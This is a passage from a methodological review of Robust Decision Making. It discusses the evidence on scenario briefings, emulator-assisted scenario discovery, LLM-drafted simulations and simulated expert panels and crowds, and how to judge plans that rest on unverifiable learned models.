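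The European Environment Agency's review describes a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, which van 't Klooster and van Asselt observed closely. The team built its scenarios on two axes that were supposed to give everyone a common understanding. The observers found three contradictory interpretations of the axes, and the project went ahead without resolving them. A questionnaire asking whether the axes were clear might have missed this, since each person could have been sure of a different meaning.

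None of the results above shows whether participants knew what the model left out or could apply a discovered scenario to a new case. Researchers could test this by asking participants a few questions after a briefing, such as whether the 72 percent for the biofuel box is a probability, or whether the first Lima study included a drought longer than any on record.

People can also accept a plan without believing the model behind it. According to Lempert's 2016 slides, someone at a public meeting asked the planning director of the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California whether he trusted the climate models. He replied that he did not necessarily trust them but did trust the agency's contingency plans. His answer is sensible if the plans would work in climates very different from those in the models, but less reassuring if the only evidence for the plans comes from runs that use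 the same models.

### Who produced the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from people who developed the method. Lempert co-authored the fishery study, the 2015 experiments and the RAND report on the workshops, Groves, Knopman and colleagues' *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (2008). That report was meant as an archive and a basis for refining the approach, not as a controlled trial.

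Developers have reasons to choose tasks and measures that suit their method, as the fishery study's definition of a correct decision shows. But they have also published unflattering results, including the low ratings for ease of explanation. The European Environment Agency's review, based on a study by Lempert and three researchers at RAND Europe, found "little compelling evidence" for the significant claims people often make about the benefits of scenarios.

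Only one of the 52 sources in the review measured the effect of scenario use on organisations' performance. In that study, which covered the British water supply and IT consulting industries, firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that better performance could instead lead to scenario use, because stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning.

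Phadnis's team at MIT provides some evidence from outside RAND, although it studied scenario planning rather than RDM. Ram's (2012) thesis on combining scenarios with multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores options against several goals, also includes a behavioural experiment.

More recent work has called for better evidence but supplied little of it. Derbyshire (2022) argues in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that there was already a pressing need to show whether such tools work, and that the coronavirus pandemic made it more urgent. Parker said in 2023 that researchers had largely neglected how cognitive biases affect people who use scenarios. Steinmann (2024) notes that there is little work on evaluating model-generated scenarios and offers visual and statistical ways to do so, but these do not replace tests with decision makers.

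Parker said experiments are scarce because few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and their tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Agencies could avoid some of these problems by running trials within their own planning. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned working experts to different scenarios during real planning workshops. An agency could probably assign experts to different kinds of briefing in the same way, then measure both their choices and their understanding.

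## Using AI systems to carry out the analysis

An RDM analysis can take months of expert time, as it did in Lima, and a slow simulation adds days of computing. Researchers have tried to shorten several steps with AI. Emulators let analysts search far more futures than they have time to simulate. Researchers have also used language models to draft the simulation itself, to stand in for the experts who write scenarios, and to simulate the people whose reactions determine whether a plan works. The evidence is best for emulators, because researchers can check them against the simulations they imitate.

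### Searching more futures with an emulator

To build an emulator, analysts run the slow simulation a few hundred times and give a learning algorithm the factor values and the result of every run. The algorithm fits a function that predicts the result for combinations nobody has run. REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) uses such a function to help PRIM when the ensemble is small. It works in four steps:

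1. The program trains a random forest on the ensemble. This is a collection of trees like those in CART, each fitted to a different random selection of the runs, whose predictions the program combines.
2. It draws 100,000 new futures evenly from the same ranges.
3. The forest labels each new future as a failure or a success, or gives its probability of failure.
4. PRIM searches the 100,000 labelled futures for a box.

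With a model as slow as Lima's, simulating 100,000 futures would take one computer almost a year.

REDS helps because PRIM judges a slice only by the runs inside it, which is why it limits irrelevant factors when the ensemble is small. The forest uses all the runs to predict what happens in each part of the range. Suppose there are 400 runs, so that a 5 percent slice along an irrelevant factor holds just 20, and 8 percent of the futures in that slice are failures. Arzamasov compares the expected squared errors of the two estimates:

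real runs only: μ(1 − μ) / n

emulator: (μ − μₐ)² + μₐ(1 − μₐ) / k

Here μ is the true share of failures in the slice, n is the number of real runs in it, μₐ is the share the emulator would predict given unlimited futures, and k is the number of labelled futures in the slice. In the example, the first error is 0.08 × 0.92 / 20, or about 0.0037. Its square root is about 0.06, so the estimate is typically off by about 6 percentage points. With 100,000 labelled futures, k is 5,000 and the last term almost disappears, so nearly all the remaining error is the emulator's bias. Arzamasov found that the emulator's estimate for this slice was typically off by about 1.4 points.

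The main test used 32 mathematical functions and one simulation of a power grid. Arzamasov repeated each test 50 times and evaluated the boxes on 10,000 separate futures labelled by the original function or simulation. The table gives the averages. Consistency measures how similar the boxes from two different samples are, calculated as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover.

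| Method | Runs | Area under the coverage–density curve | Density of the purest box | Consistency | Irrelevant factors limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 400 | 41% | 81% | 43% | 2.8 |
| REDS, pass-or-fail labels | 400 | 49% | 91% | 53% | 0.1 |
| REDS, probability labels | 400 | 49% | 93% | 51% | 0.4 |
| PRIM | 1,600 | 49% | 91% | 47% | 2.2 |

The last column covers the 19 functions in which some factors have no effect. With 400 runs, REDS did about as well as PRIM with 1,600, so Arzamasov reports that it needs about 75 percent fewer runs. For a model as slow as Lima's, this would cut computing time from five and a half days to 33 hours. REDS also placed far fewer limits on irrelevant factors, so a briefing would contain fewer meaningless conditions.

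Most of these tests used formulas that a computer can evaluate instantly, but the power grid test shows some of the difficulties of a real simulation. REDS found better boxes than PRIM in that test, but every method except one variant restricted to a few factors produced boxes with 10 to 12 limits, which is too many for a briefing. REDS was less consistent than PRIM with small samples, and became more consistent than PRIM only with more than 800 runs.

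Arzamasov also flipped half of the power grid's labels at random, so that they contained no information. The searches still found boxes with densities of 57 to 64 percent, compared with 54 percent across all futures. In this model the cases of interest lie away from the edges of the ranges, so almost any trimming raises the density at first. A box only slightly denser than the full set of futures is therefore weak evidence of a real pattern.

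An inaccurate emulator can still help PRIM choose what to cut. In *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets*, Arzamasov (2020) found that, on one test function, the emulator's estimates had larger errors than the real runs for all 40 slices that PRIM could cut first. Yet PRIM missed the three clearly best slices in 26 percent of trials with the real runs and in only 0.3 percent with the emulator. The emulator's errors had left the ranking of the slices intact. Arzamasov also suggests using the forest to choose which futures to simulate next, which is difficult with PRIM alone because it has no obvious measure of its own uncertainty.

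The forest's labels are predictions, so analysts should check the final box with new runs of the real simulation before they quote its density.

### Drafting the model from a description

Before an emulator can be trained, someone has to build the simulation it will imitate. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to write the first version of a simulation. Their workflow has four prompts. In the first, people give a plain description of the problem and ask for the parts of a model, which correspond closely to the entries in an XLRM table. They then ask for the perspectives of different stakeholders, each with their own decisions and goals, then for a single model that combines these perspectives, and finally for a Python program that EMA Workbench can run. After each prompt, people compare the output with a checklist or test the program, and ask for corrections.

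The researchers tried this on two hypothetical problems. One was the lake problem, a standard exercise much like Lempert and Collins's polluted lake. The other was about a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market. They described the market once in full and once without most of the details. The table shows the average number of corrections each step needed over four attempts.

| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
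|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts of the model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add stakeholders' perspectives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

One of the errors shows what a missed correction could do. In one attempt at the lake problem, ChatGPT's first answer treated the pollution level at which the lake tips and fills with algae as a constant. The level actually depends on how the lake behaves:

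Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − b·Xₜ + εₜ

Here Xₜ is the pollution in year t, aₜ is what the town adds, b is the share the lake removes naturally, q controls how strongly the lake recycles old pollution, and εₜ is natural inflow. The lake tips when recycling exceeds removal. If q is 2, the tipping point is a pollution level of about 0.54 when b is 0.42, but about 0.33 when b is 0.3. Because b is deeply uncertain, it varies between futures. A program that fixed the tipping point at 0.54 would record a lake with a b of 0.3 and a pollution level of 0.4 as safe, although it had already tipped, and scenario discovery would then search for patterns in data with wrong labels.

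The researchers caught this error with their checklist. They then found three more in the lake program, including a search for the tipping point over the wrong range and an incorrect distribution for the natural inflow. The market programs mishandled bids at exactly the market price. Pei and colleagues warn that code written this way can run without crashing and still give wrong results.

After the corrections, the lake program matched EMA Workbench's standard version, apart from differences caused by the random inflow. This comparison used only one set of values for the uncertain factors, whereas an RDM study would run the program with hundreds or thousands of sets. The standard version is also public, so ChatGPT may have seen it in training, which is partly why the researchers added the market problem.

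The researchers checked the output themselves against descriptions they had written beforehand, and no stakeholders took part. A team with a new problem would have no such descriptions to check against. The test also discouraged additions to the descriptions. In the brief market case, ChatGPT's answer allowed for long-term shifts in some of the constants, and the researchers had this removed because it was not in their description. They avoided the slower "Thinking" version of the model partly because it kept adding components. In a real project, an uncertainty that nobody had mentioned could be the most useful part of the answer. The first Lima study, for example, left out long droughts.

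Pei and colleagues also suggest that language models could identify overlooked stakeholders, but in their experiments the researchers named the perspectives themselves. The study shows that ChatGPT can draft a small model that people can correct if they already know the answer. The researchers did not test whether this saves time or whether people who do not know the answer would notice the errors.

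### Simulated expert panels

Ross and Ross went further and replaced the experts. Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, is Ross and Ross (2026), *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. It uses cross-impact balance, the scoring method in Ross's work on shocks, to build scenarios of Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated the contributions of every participant in three workshops:

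- Five experts, in fields such as energy policy and infrastructure, chose 15 factors with three states each and scored how they influence one another.
- Ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers and environmental groups, compared possible pathways and selected one.
- Three modelling specialists turned the selected pathway into numbers, such as a carbon price for each period.

Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores, which is a lot of work for a human panel. Gemini assigned the scores and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. A program then sampled the scores 10,000 times, varying them more where confidence was low, and each sample produced one pathway to 2050.

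To rank the four pathways that reached the final comparison, the program calculated a value for each:

V(p) = (1/R) · Σ w(r, c) · s(p, c), summed over stakeholders r and criteria c

Here R is the number of stakeholders, w(r, c) is the weight that stakeholder r gives to criterion c, such as cost or fairness, and s(p, c) is the agreed score of pathway p on that criterion. Because all ten stakeholders use the same scores, the ranking depends only on their average weights. A stakeholder with unusual priorities counts for only a tenth of the result, although the transcript still records the disagreement.

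The workshops ran without human intervention, and the paper does not compare their output with that of a human panel. Ross and Ross emphasise that anyone can audit the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 17 hours, and the reader would need to know German energy policy well to spot a poor judgement. The paper reports no review of this kind by outside experts.

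The panel was instructed to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so its selection of a pathway that reaches net zero is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would choose. One language model also generated all the disagreements between participants. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts, but they did not try this. One of them works at Google, which made the model they used.

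They acknowledge several weaknesses in the results. Scores that are consistent with one another can still produce an implausible story. The carbon price stays flat until 2040 and jumps in 2045, because the method gives each state of a factor a single number. The workshops also did not check that related numbers agree, such as total electricity demand and the share of energy use that is electric.

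With 10,000 samples, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way if half of them reach net zero, but this margin doesn't account for errors in Gemini's scores, which are the main uncertainty. If Gemini rated its confidence too highly, the sampled pathways will be too similar. The study shows that a language model can complete every stage of the procedure, but not that it completes them correctly. Researchers could start to test this by asking human experts to score the same 15 factors and checking how often they agree with Gemini on whether one factor promotes or hinders another.

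Choosing one pathway also goes against the purpose of RDM, because the energy models that use that pathway again start from agreed assumptions. Ross and Ross do add a few extreme cases and alternative pathways, but an RDM team would probably get more from the full set of 10,000, because it could test a plan against all of them.

### Simulated crowds

An evacuation plan depends on how thousands of people react to a warning. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates 12,278 people at a university's outdoor graduation ceremony. Each simulated person has a written description and belongs to a group. After a change in a person's surroundings, such as an announcement or a nearby fire, a small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, chooses where that person goes and gives a reason. An ordinary program handles walking, crowding and the spread of the hazard. While the simulation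 runs, users can move staff, block exits, reword an announcement or question any simulated person.

Five emergency planners from one university team, three of whom had been interviewed during the system's design, tried it in tornado and shooter scenarios. In individual sessions, they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes. One planner noticed that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium to reach the only accessible exit, a problem the team had not raised in its earlier discussion-based exercises. The team can confirm this with a map of the stadium, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the simulated people behave realistically.

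The predicted number of deaths depends on how the simulated people behave, and the planners found reasons to doubt that this behavior was realistic. In the shooter scenario, the simulated people gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner questioned them and discovered that they were trying to agree within their groups before moving. Another planner noticed that their answers were too similar. If the language model gives thousands of simulated people the same unrealistic habit, simulating more of them will not correct it.

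Three of the planners later worked together on the shooter scenario and produced one of the best results, with the fewest deaths. But they had already practised the scenario individually, and the result came from the same simulation they had practised on, so it is not evidence that their plan would save more lives in a real attack.

Li and colleagues say the system is meant for exploring plans and does not produce calibrated forecasts. Their study had no comparison group, so discussing a good map might have revealed the problem with the ramp just as well.

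The planners tried only a handful of futures by hand, so this was not an RDM analysis, but the system may be fast enough for one. Most rounds take about a second and a simulation has 150 rounds by default, so running one plan through 300 futures would take about 12.5 hours, or somewhat longer because some rounds are slower. Analysts would also have to repeat some futures to see how much the language model's answers vary. They could treat the crowd's behaviour as another uncertain factor, for example by including futures in which people flee without consulting their group. A plan that works only when people stop to confer would fail in those futures.

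### Analysing AI policy

None of these projects dealt with AI policy, but an RDM analysis of it could begin with a very simple model. Suppose a government is considering a rule that requires outside testing of powerful AI models before release. If the rule's only benefit is to prevent harm from dangerous models, it is worth its cost when:

d × c × H > K

Here d is the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, c is the chance that testing finds it and stops the release, H is the harm the release would cause, and K is the cost of testing and delay. If K is $50 million, H is $10 billion and c is 50 percent, the rule is worthwhile when d is above 1 percent. If c is only 10 percent, d has to be above 5 percent. The parties may dispute all four numbers, so analysts could vary them together and search for the conditions under which the rule costs more than it saves.

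The formula leaves out how companies would respond. Some might release their models in another country, and others might test more carefully on their own. Analysts could build several versions of the formula with different responses, and a language model could help draft them. But the rule would also apply to the companies that make the leading language models. If analysts use one of those companies' models to draft the analysis or to represent industry in a simulated panel, they should repeat the work with models from other developers and have people review the assumptions that differ.

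## Briefings that rest on a model no one can check

When a utility tests its plan on an ordinary simulation, a board member can ask to see the code that turns rainfall into river flow. If the utility buys its projections from a company that uses a neural network, the company has no such code to show. A neural network is a learned model, meaning a program that fits a very large set of internal numbers to past examples. Users can change its inputs and record its outputs, but they cannot read its assumptions from those numbers. Judges and doctors face the same difficulty when a learned model rates a defendant or a patient.

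Under RDM, these people would run the model many times, as they would any simulation, and act on a short description of the runs in which a plan fails. Research on unvalidated models and research on explaining learned models each partly address whether this is wise. Connecting the two bodies of research is an inference. The examples below are invented unless they name a source.

### The argument in favour

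The problem is older than machine learning. In *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, Brewer (1975) blamed both users and experts for poor control over models, because users did not know how experts had generated the information in a model and the experts took no responsibility for it.

RDM grew out of work with models that nobody could validate, so its analysts don't need a model that predicts well. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, suggested attaching a qualifier, such as "valid for exploratory analysis", to models that are good enough for that use but not for prediction. Analysts could label a learned model the same way.

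The output also suits people who cannot read the model. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert 2021) describes a stress test of the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan, which aimed to meet goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. The researchers used a simple model fitted to the regional agency's travel model. Using scenario discovery, they found that the plan's success or failure depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of cars and on how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth. A council member can argue about future fuel efficiency without having seen either model.

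A box is also a claim that people can test. If the plan fails when river flow falls, it should fail in new runs with low flow, and a few contrary results count against the claim. A box also need not be exact to support a decision. In the break-even example, where the current plan fails in 72 percent of futures inside the box and 3 percent outside, hedging is worthwhile if the box is more than about 16 percent likely. If the true failure rate inside the box were only 60 percent, that threshold would rise to about 20 percent. A group that considers the box 40 percent likely would hedge either way.

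### The argument against

Exploratory modelling works by varying assumptions that somebody wrote down. The Lima team, for example, assumed that river flow changes in proportion to rainfall. A hydrologist who disagrees can find that rule, replace it, and run the futures again. If a learned model predicts the flow instead, analysts can still vary the rainfall, but they cannot see or change the rule that connects it to flow, so any error in that rule carries into every run.

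Suppose a learned model understates demand by 10 percent in every future because its training data come from years when the city restricted water use. In the reservoir example, the plan actually fails in 36 percent of futures, and the box "river flow falls" has a density of 79 percent. With the faulty demand figures, analysts would report a failure rate of 30 percent and a density of 70 percent. Running 300,000 futures instead of 300 would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it would stay near 30 percent because every future would contain the same error.

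A defender of the method can reply that written models hide errors too. Nobody could see from Lima's runs that the ensemble lacked long droughts, and the combat models that RAND's critics attacked were too large for most users to follow. The difference is one of degree, but it matters in RDM's own tradition. Hodges, who defended the use of bad models, wrote that he was defending not black boxes but "simple, dumb-looking, transparent boxes that do the job". Bigelow and Davis advise that experts in the subject should be able to understand a model and explain its findings in real-world terms. All three accept models that nobody can validate, but they still want people to be able to understand them.

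Analysts can partly account for errors in a model they cannot inspect by multiplying its demand figures by a number between 0.85 and 1.15 and treating that number as one more uncertain factor. This would have included the 10 percent error among the possibilities. The method works only for errors whose general form somebody has guessed, and it would not reveal a model that is accurate in normal years and badly wrong in hot ones.

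They can also ask the supplier for the range of its training data. If river flow in those data varied only from 30 percent below the average to 40 percent above it, 53 percent of futures spread evenly over Lima's range would fall outside the training data on that factor alone. RDM tests extreme conditions by design, so it runs a learned model on the inputs that its training data cover least.

### Reading the model through a summary

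Another response is to summarise the learned model in rules that people can read. A box found in a learned model's runs is one such summary. Researchers judge these summaries by fidelity, or how closely they match the model's outputs. *ReasonX* (2026) reports a decision tree three levels deep that matched a more complex model on 92.1 percent of held-out cases. A deeper tree would match more often, but its rules would be longer.

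A summary with high fidelity to a model can still describe the world poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple summaries to neural networks that predict quantities. Some matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the summary predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. Density and coverage have the same limitation, because analysts calculate them from the learned model's labels.

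A summary can even match the model perfectly yet leave out the factor that matters most. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with a program for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They wrote the program as readable rules so that experts in law and criminal justice could judge it directly. Their summary left out race and gender and favoured factors the experts would expect, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program when they saw this summary than when they saw the program itself.

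Such a summary is possible because other factors can stand in for the missing ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading summary of an untrustworthy model exists whenever:

E + 2R + A ≤ T

Here E is the error of the best readable summary of the model. R is the error of the best model that imitates the original without the forbidden factors, and A is the extra error from keeping those factors out of the second model's summary as well. T is the largest error that users will tolerate. If E is 2 percent, R is 3 percent and A is 1 percent, the total is 9 percent, so users who accept a summary that is wrong in up to 10 percent of cases could be misled.

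Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, but analysts could do the same thing by accident. Suppose a city runs short of water whenever the operator of an upstream reservoir withholds it. In the training data, the operator did this in the driest tenth of years and in no others, and the analysts draw 1,000 futures that keep this pattern. The plan fails in 100 futures, all in the driest tenth. The box "river flow is in its lowest tenth" has 100 percent coverage and density, and every statement in the briefing is accurate. But the city would spend its money preparing for drought when it might have negotiated a contract with the operator, and it would be unprepared for a dispute in a wet year.

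*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses stricter tests for the rules that people propose as summaries of learned models. Its subject is neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. A rule has to pass four tests:

- Its scores track the model's own scores with a correlation of at least 0.85, so it must match how confident the model is as well as its final choice.
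- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's, averaged over 49 datasets.
- An agreement statistic, kappa, is at least 0.8.
- It still matches the model after researchers disable the parts of the model that the rule does not mention.

Only the fourth test could detect a stand-in factor. Decision makers' analysts usually cannot disable parts of a supplier's model, but they can do something similar by sampling its inputs independently. In the reservoir example, they could draw the operator's behaviour independently of river flow. About 10 of the 100 futures with withheld water would then fall in the driest tenth, and the box's coverage and density would both drop from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Independent sampling can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, but here they help by separating two factors that always moved together. If the operator's decision is not one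 of the model's inputs, the analysts cannot do this, and the runs cannot reveal the problem.

### What 5 percent of wrong labels can do

Suppose a learned model labels 1,000 futures as failures or successes, and the plan would really fail in 100 of them. The model gets 5 percent of the labels wrong at random. It marks 95 of the real failures correctly and misses 5, and it wrongly marks 45 of the 900 successes as failures. That makes 140 flagged futures, of which 95 are real. A box that held exactly those 140 would appear to have a density of 100 percent, and its true density would be 95/140, or 68 percent. In general:

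true density of the flagged futures = f(1 − e) / [f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e]

Here f is the share of futures in which the plan actually fails, and e is the share of labels that are wrong. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, the true density is 89 percent when the plan fails in 30 percent of futures, but only 28 percent when it fails in 2 percent. Wrong labels therefore lower the true density most when failures are rare, and people are least likely to find rare failures without a search.

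The 68 percent figure assumes that one box can hold all the flagged futures and nothing else. Random errors would be scattered over the whole range, so no box could isolate them. The effect depends on where the errors lie, and the table compares three ways a model could get 50 of the 1,000 labels wrong.

| Where the 50 wrong labels lie | Runs in the box | Density and coverage the analysts see | True density and coverage |
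|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random; the box surrounds the real failures | 100 | 95% and 68% | 100% and 100% |
| 45 successes next to the real failures, and 5 failures at the far edge | 140 | 100% and 100% | 68% and 95% |
| 50 failures in a separate region that the model marks as safe | 50 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% |

Scattered errors make a good box look worse than it is, which might lead the analysts to run more futures. Clustered errors are more dangerous because the results look perfect. Learned models could easily produce clustered errors, since a model trained without severe droughts will probably be wrong about most of them.

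Published tests of noisy labels mostly cover the milder case, where errors don't depend on the inputs. Arzamasov flipped labels at random and found that the boxes got worse as the error rate rose, though searches that used an emulator still beat ordinary PRIM at every rate he tried below one half. Even scattered errors can hurt a small ensemble. In a test with 100 runs, nine of them real failures, one wrong label near the edge of the range delayed PRIM's cut there until it had made all the other useful ones.

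### When someone can check individual results

An inspector can dig up a pipe that a model has marked as leaking, and an analyst can rerun one future on the slow simulation that an emulator imitates. If the model is wrong in a share e of futures, the chance that n random checks reveal no error is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 5 percent, the chance of finding no error is 5.1 percent after 58 random checks and 4.8 percent after 59. So a team that makes 59 random checks and finds no error can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. On a model as slow as Lima's, one computer could finish the 59 runs in about five hours. A team that wants to allow for one error should plan 93 checks from the start, or 124 to allow for two. Adding checks only after an error is found weakens the guarantee.

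The result holds only for futures drawn in the same way as the ones checked. Suppose a model is wrong about the 2 percent of futures with the worst droughts and right about all the others. A sample of 59 would include none of those droughts about 30 percent of the time, and the team could then truthfully report an error rate below 5 percent. If such droughts became ten times as common, the error rate would rise to 20 percent.

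Checks are therefore better aimed at the claims in the briefing. In the second row of the table, where the box seems to contain only failures but only 68 percent of its cases are failures, ten random checks inside the box would find at least one success about 98 percent of the time. In the third row, where the model has missed a whole region of failures, the checks have to be outside the box, and 59 random checks there would find at least one missed failure about 96 percent of the time.

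When a system runs every day, people can measure its results directly and ignore the model. Hodges describes DRIVE, a RAND program that scheduled repairs at Air Force depots using a model that made part failures look too predictable. He considered this flaw irrelevant as long as someone could measure the depots' performance without relying on the model, and early results from a prototype in Ogden were encouraging. He warned against testing such a system on its own model, which is the easiest possible test because it satisfies all of the system's assumptions. For the same reason, running a learned model a second time does not check its first answer.

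Scenario discovery shows the team where to look, and a day or two of checking can confirm or refute what it found, so RDM seems well suited to this situation. For plans that span decades, however, the check usually compares the learned model with a slower simulation rather than with real outcomes. It can show that an emulator closely matches Lima's water model, but not that the water model describes the rivers accurately.

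### When a second model exists

If nobody can check individual results, the team may still be able to run the same futures through a second model. The team learns more if the models disagree than if they agree. On a pass-or-fail question, exactly one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. If they disagree in 18 percent of futures, their error rates must add up to at least 18 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong in at least 9 percent of futures. The team can conclude this without knowing the right answer for any future.

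Agreement is much weaker evidence, because its strength depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. The table shows two models that are each wrong in 10 percent of futures.

| Errors the models share | Futures where they disagree | Futures where they agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 18% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half | 10% | 90% | 5.6% |
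| All | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Agreement cuts the chance of a wrong label from 10 percent to about 1 percent if the models' errors are independent, but does not change it if the models share all their errors. The models also agree most often in the last row, where agreement is least informative, so a team cannot treat a high rate of agreement as evidence of independence. It has to find out whether the models have different data, methods and developers.

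Comparisons of written models have the same weakness. Elder and colleagues, who collected criticisms of energy modelling methods, note that comparing models does not reveal biases shared by the whole community of modellers. Giving every model the same inputs can also hide real uncertainty. Bigelow and Davis recommend working with a family of models that differ in detail, data and perspective, and calibrating them against one another. This may improve each model, but once analysts have adjusted one to match another, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. In the Sacramento study, for example, the researchers fitted their simple model to the agency's travel model, so a match between the two is not evidence about actual traffic.

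Models can also agree for different reasons. *ReasonX* compares two models that both correctly placed the same person in the higher of two income classes. Both relied on capital gains, but one also used the person's age and the other used education, so they might disagree about an older person with less schooling.

Scenario discovery can show where the models disagree. The team can label every future in which they disagree as a case of interest, then search for a box, a set of ranges for the uncertain inputs, that contains most of these cases. Suppose that most disagreements occur when river flow falls by more than 40 percent. The group would then know that the choice of model matters mainly in very dry futures, and it could look for a plan that works there under both. This will not find errors that both models share, but it shows people who cannot read either model where at least one of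 them is wrong.

### When there is neither

When users have no way to check a model's results and no second model to compare them with, Hodges's limit on bad models applies, and the method can produce ideas but not evidence. The analysts Hodges described could at least learn what their model assumed, while users of a learned model see only the consequences of its assumptions.

An idea can still be valuable if it makes sense without the model. Elder and colleagues give an example from a study of advanced nuclear reactors, in which the model's results improved when plants could store heat. The researchers kept asking why until they had a plain explanation that an engineer could dispute without running the model. A plant with stored heat and a larger turbine can shift its output to the hours of high demand, which leaves the middle of the day to cheap solar power and reduces the need for batteries.

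Elder and colleagues also list five suspicions that modellers should try to confirm before they trust a result. The result may come from a bug, from their choice of inputs, from the way they represented the system, or from something inside a black box that nobody can explain, or a different explanation may fit equally well. A team with only a learned model can vary the inputs and look for other explanations, but it has little hope of finding a bug in millions of fitted numbers, and it cannot represent the system differently without building another model. Unless it finds an explanation like the one for stored heat, it has to assume that the result may come from something in the black box that nobody can explain.

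Analysts can sometimes still argue from a best case, as in the spare parts argument. A RAND colleague told Hodges that the combat simulation JANUS was useful for deflating the claims of people promoting new weapons. Weapons in JANUS always worked as advertised, so real combat would be harder on them. Analysts could therefore reject a weapon that did badly in the simulation, but they could not recommend one because it did well. A city could reason the same way if it knew that a learned model had been trained only on mild years. It would have reason to doubt a plan that failed in the model, but little evidence for one that passed. However, the supplier may not know in which direction its model errs.

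The group can also ask how much trust a decision requires. In the break-even example, hedging pays if the failure conditions are more than 1/7 likely. If the group is unsure whether those conditions really cause failure, it should compare 1/7 with the product of two probabilities:

p × q > 1/7

Here p is the chance that the conditions occur and q is the chance that the model is right about their effect. If the group thinks the conditions are 30 percent likely, it has to be at least 48 percent sure of the model before it pays for the hedge. For the cheaper hedge in the same example, which breaks even at 1/28, about 12 percent is enough. An unchecked model can therefore justify cheap or reversible precautions but seldom an expensive commitment. The formula leaves out failures that are not in the model, which the group knows nothing about.

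Briefers should not quote a density when no one can check the model, because the number would imply knowledge that nobody has. Hodges describes a programme manager who thought some decisions, such as setting the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, need a specific number that people will accept only from a model. The manager saw no harm in supplying one if the analysts were satisfied with it. Hodges replied that this conceals where the number really came from.

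### Who sets the ranges, the threshold and the plans

People who cannot inspect a model can still decide which futures to test, what counts as failure and which plans to compare, and these choices can matter as much as the model.

The city in the info-gap example was choosing between reservoirs and desalination plants. The table adds a third plan that builds half of each and shows the share of futures in which each plan meets the goal.

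| Framing | Reservoirs | Desalination | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet 90% of demand; demand of 730 to 1,790 million m³ | 64% | 52% | 63% |
| Meet 70% of demand; same range | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Meet 90% of demand; demand of 730 to 1,360 million m³ | 74% | 87% | 84% |

All three rows use the same model, but somebody who wants reservoirs can insist on the first framing, and somebody who wants desalination can lower the goal or narrow the range. The mixed plan comes within three percentage points of the best in every row, so the two sides might settle on it without agreeing about the framing, as long as whoever draws up the list of plans includes it.

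Elder and colleagues report a related criticism of RDM, that its results are sensitive to the rules of thumb analysts use to decide which futures are plausible. The danger is greater when one company both supplies the model and suggests the ranges, because no one else controls any part of the analysis. The same danger arises when a language model drafts both the simulation and the list of uncertainties. As a precaution, the people affected by the decision can write down the ranges, the threshold and the plans before the supplier runs anything. If they disagree, each side can write its own version, and the supplier can run them all.

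RDM's developers have long wanted participants to have this role. Lempert's 2021 slides describe a cycle in which participants debate how to frame the problem, analysts respond with results, and participants revise their instructions. In his 2025 paper, he argues for using several models instead of one and for producing solutions with the people affected.

The slides also include an example of giving each side its own framing. A hypothetical town is deciding how much to allow development that could pollute its lake. Lempert and a colleague ran a separate RDM analysis for each of three outlooks (hierarchist, egalitarian and individualist), which they took from a theory of how people perceive risk. They then used regret to measure each group's preferred solutions against the other two groups' goals, and looked for a compromise that all three could accept. To make the options more acceptable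 to egalitarians, they added a rule that the town regulates pollution at a constant level until development becomes clean enough.

The participants in this exercise were theoretical types, not real residents. Every analysis used the same simple lake model, so separate framings would not have exposed an error in it. They do keep somebody else's choice of goals and limits from settling the question before people see any results.
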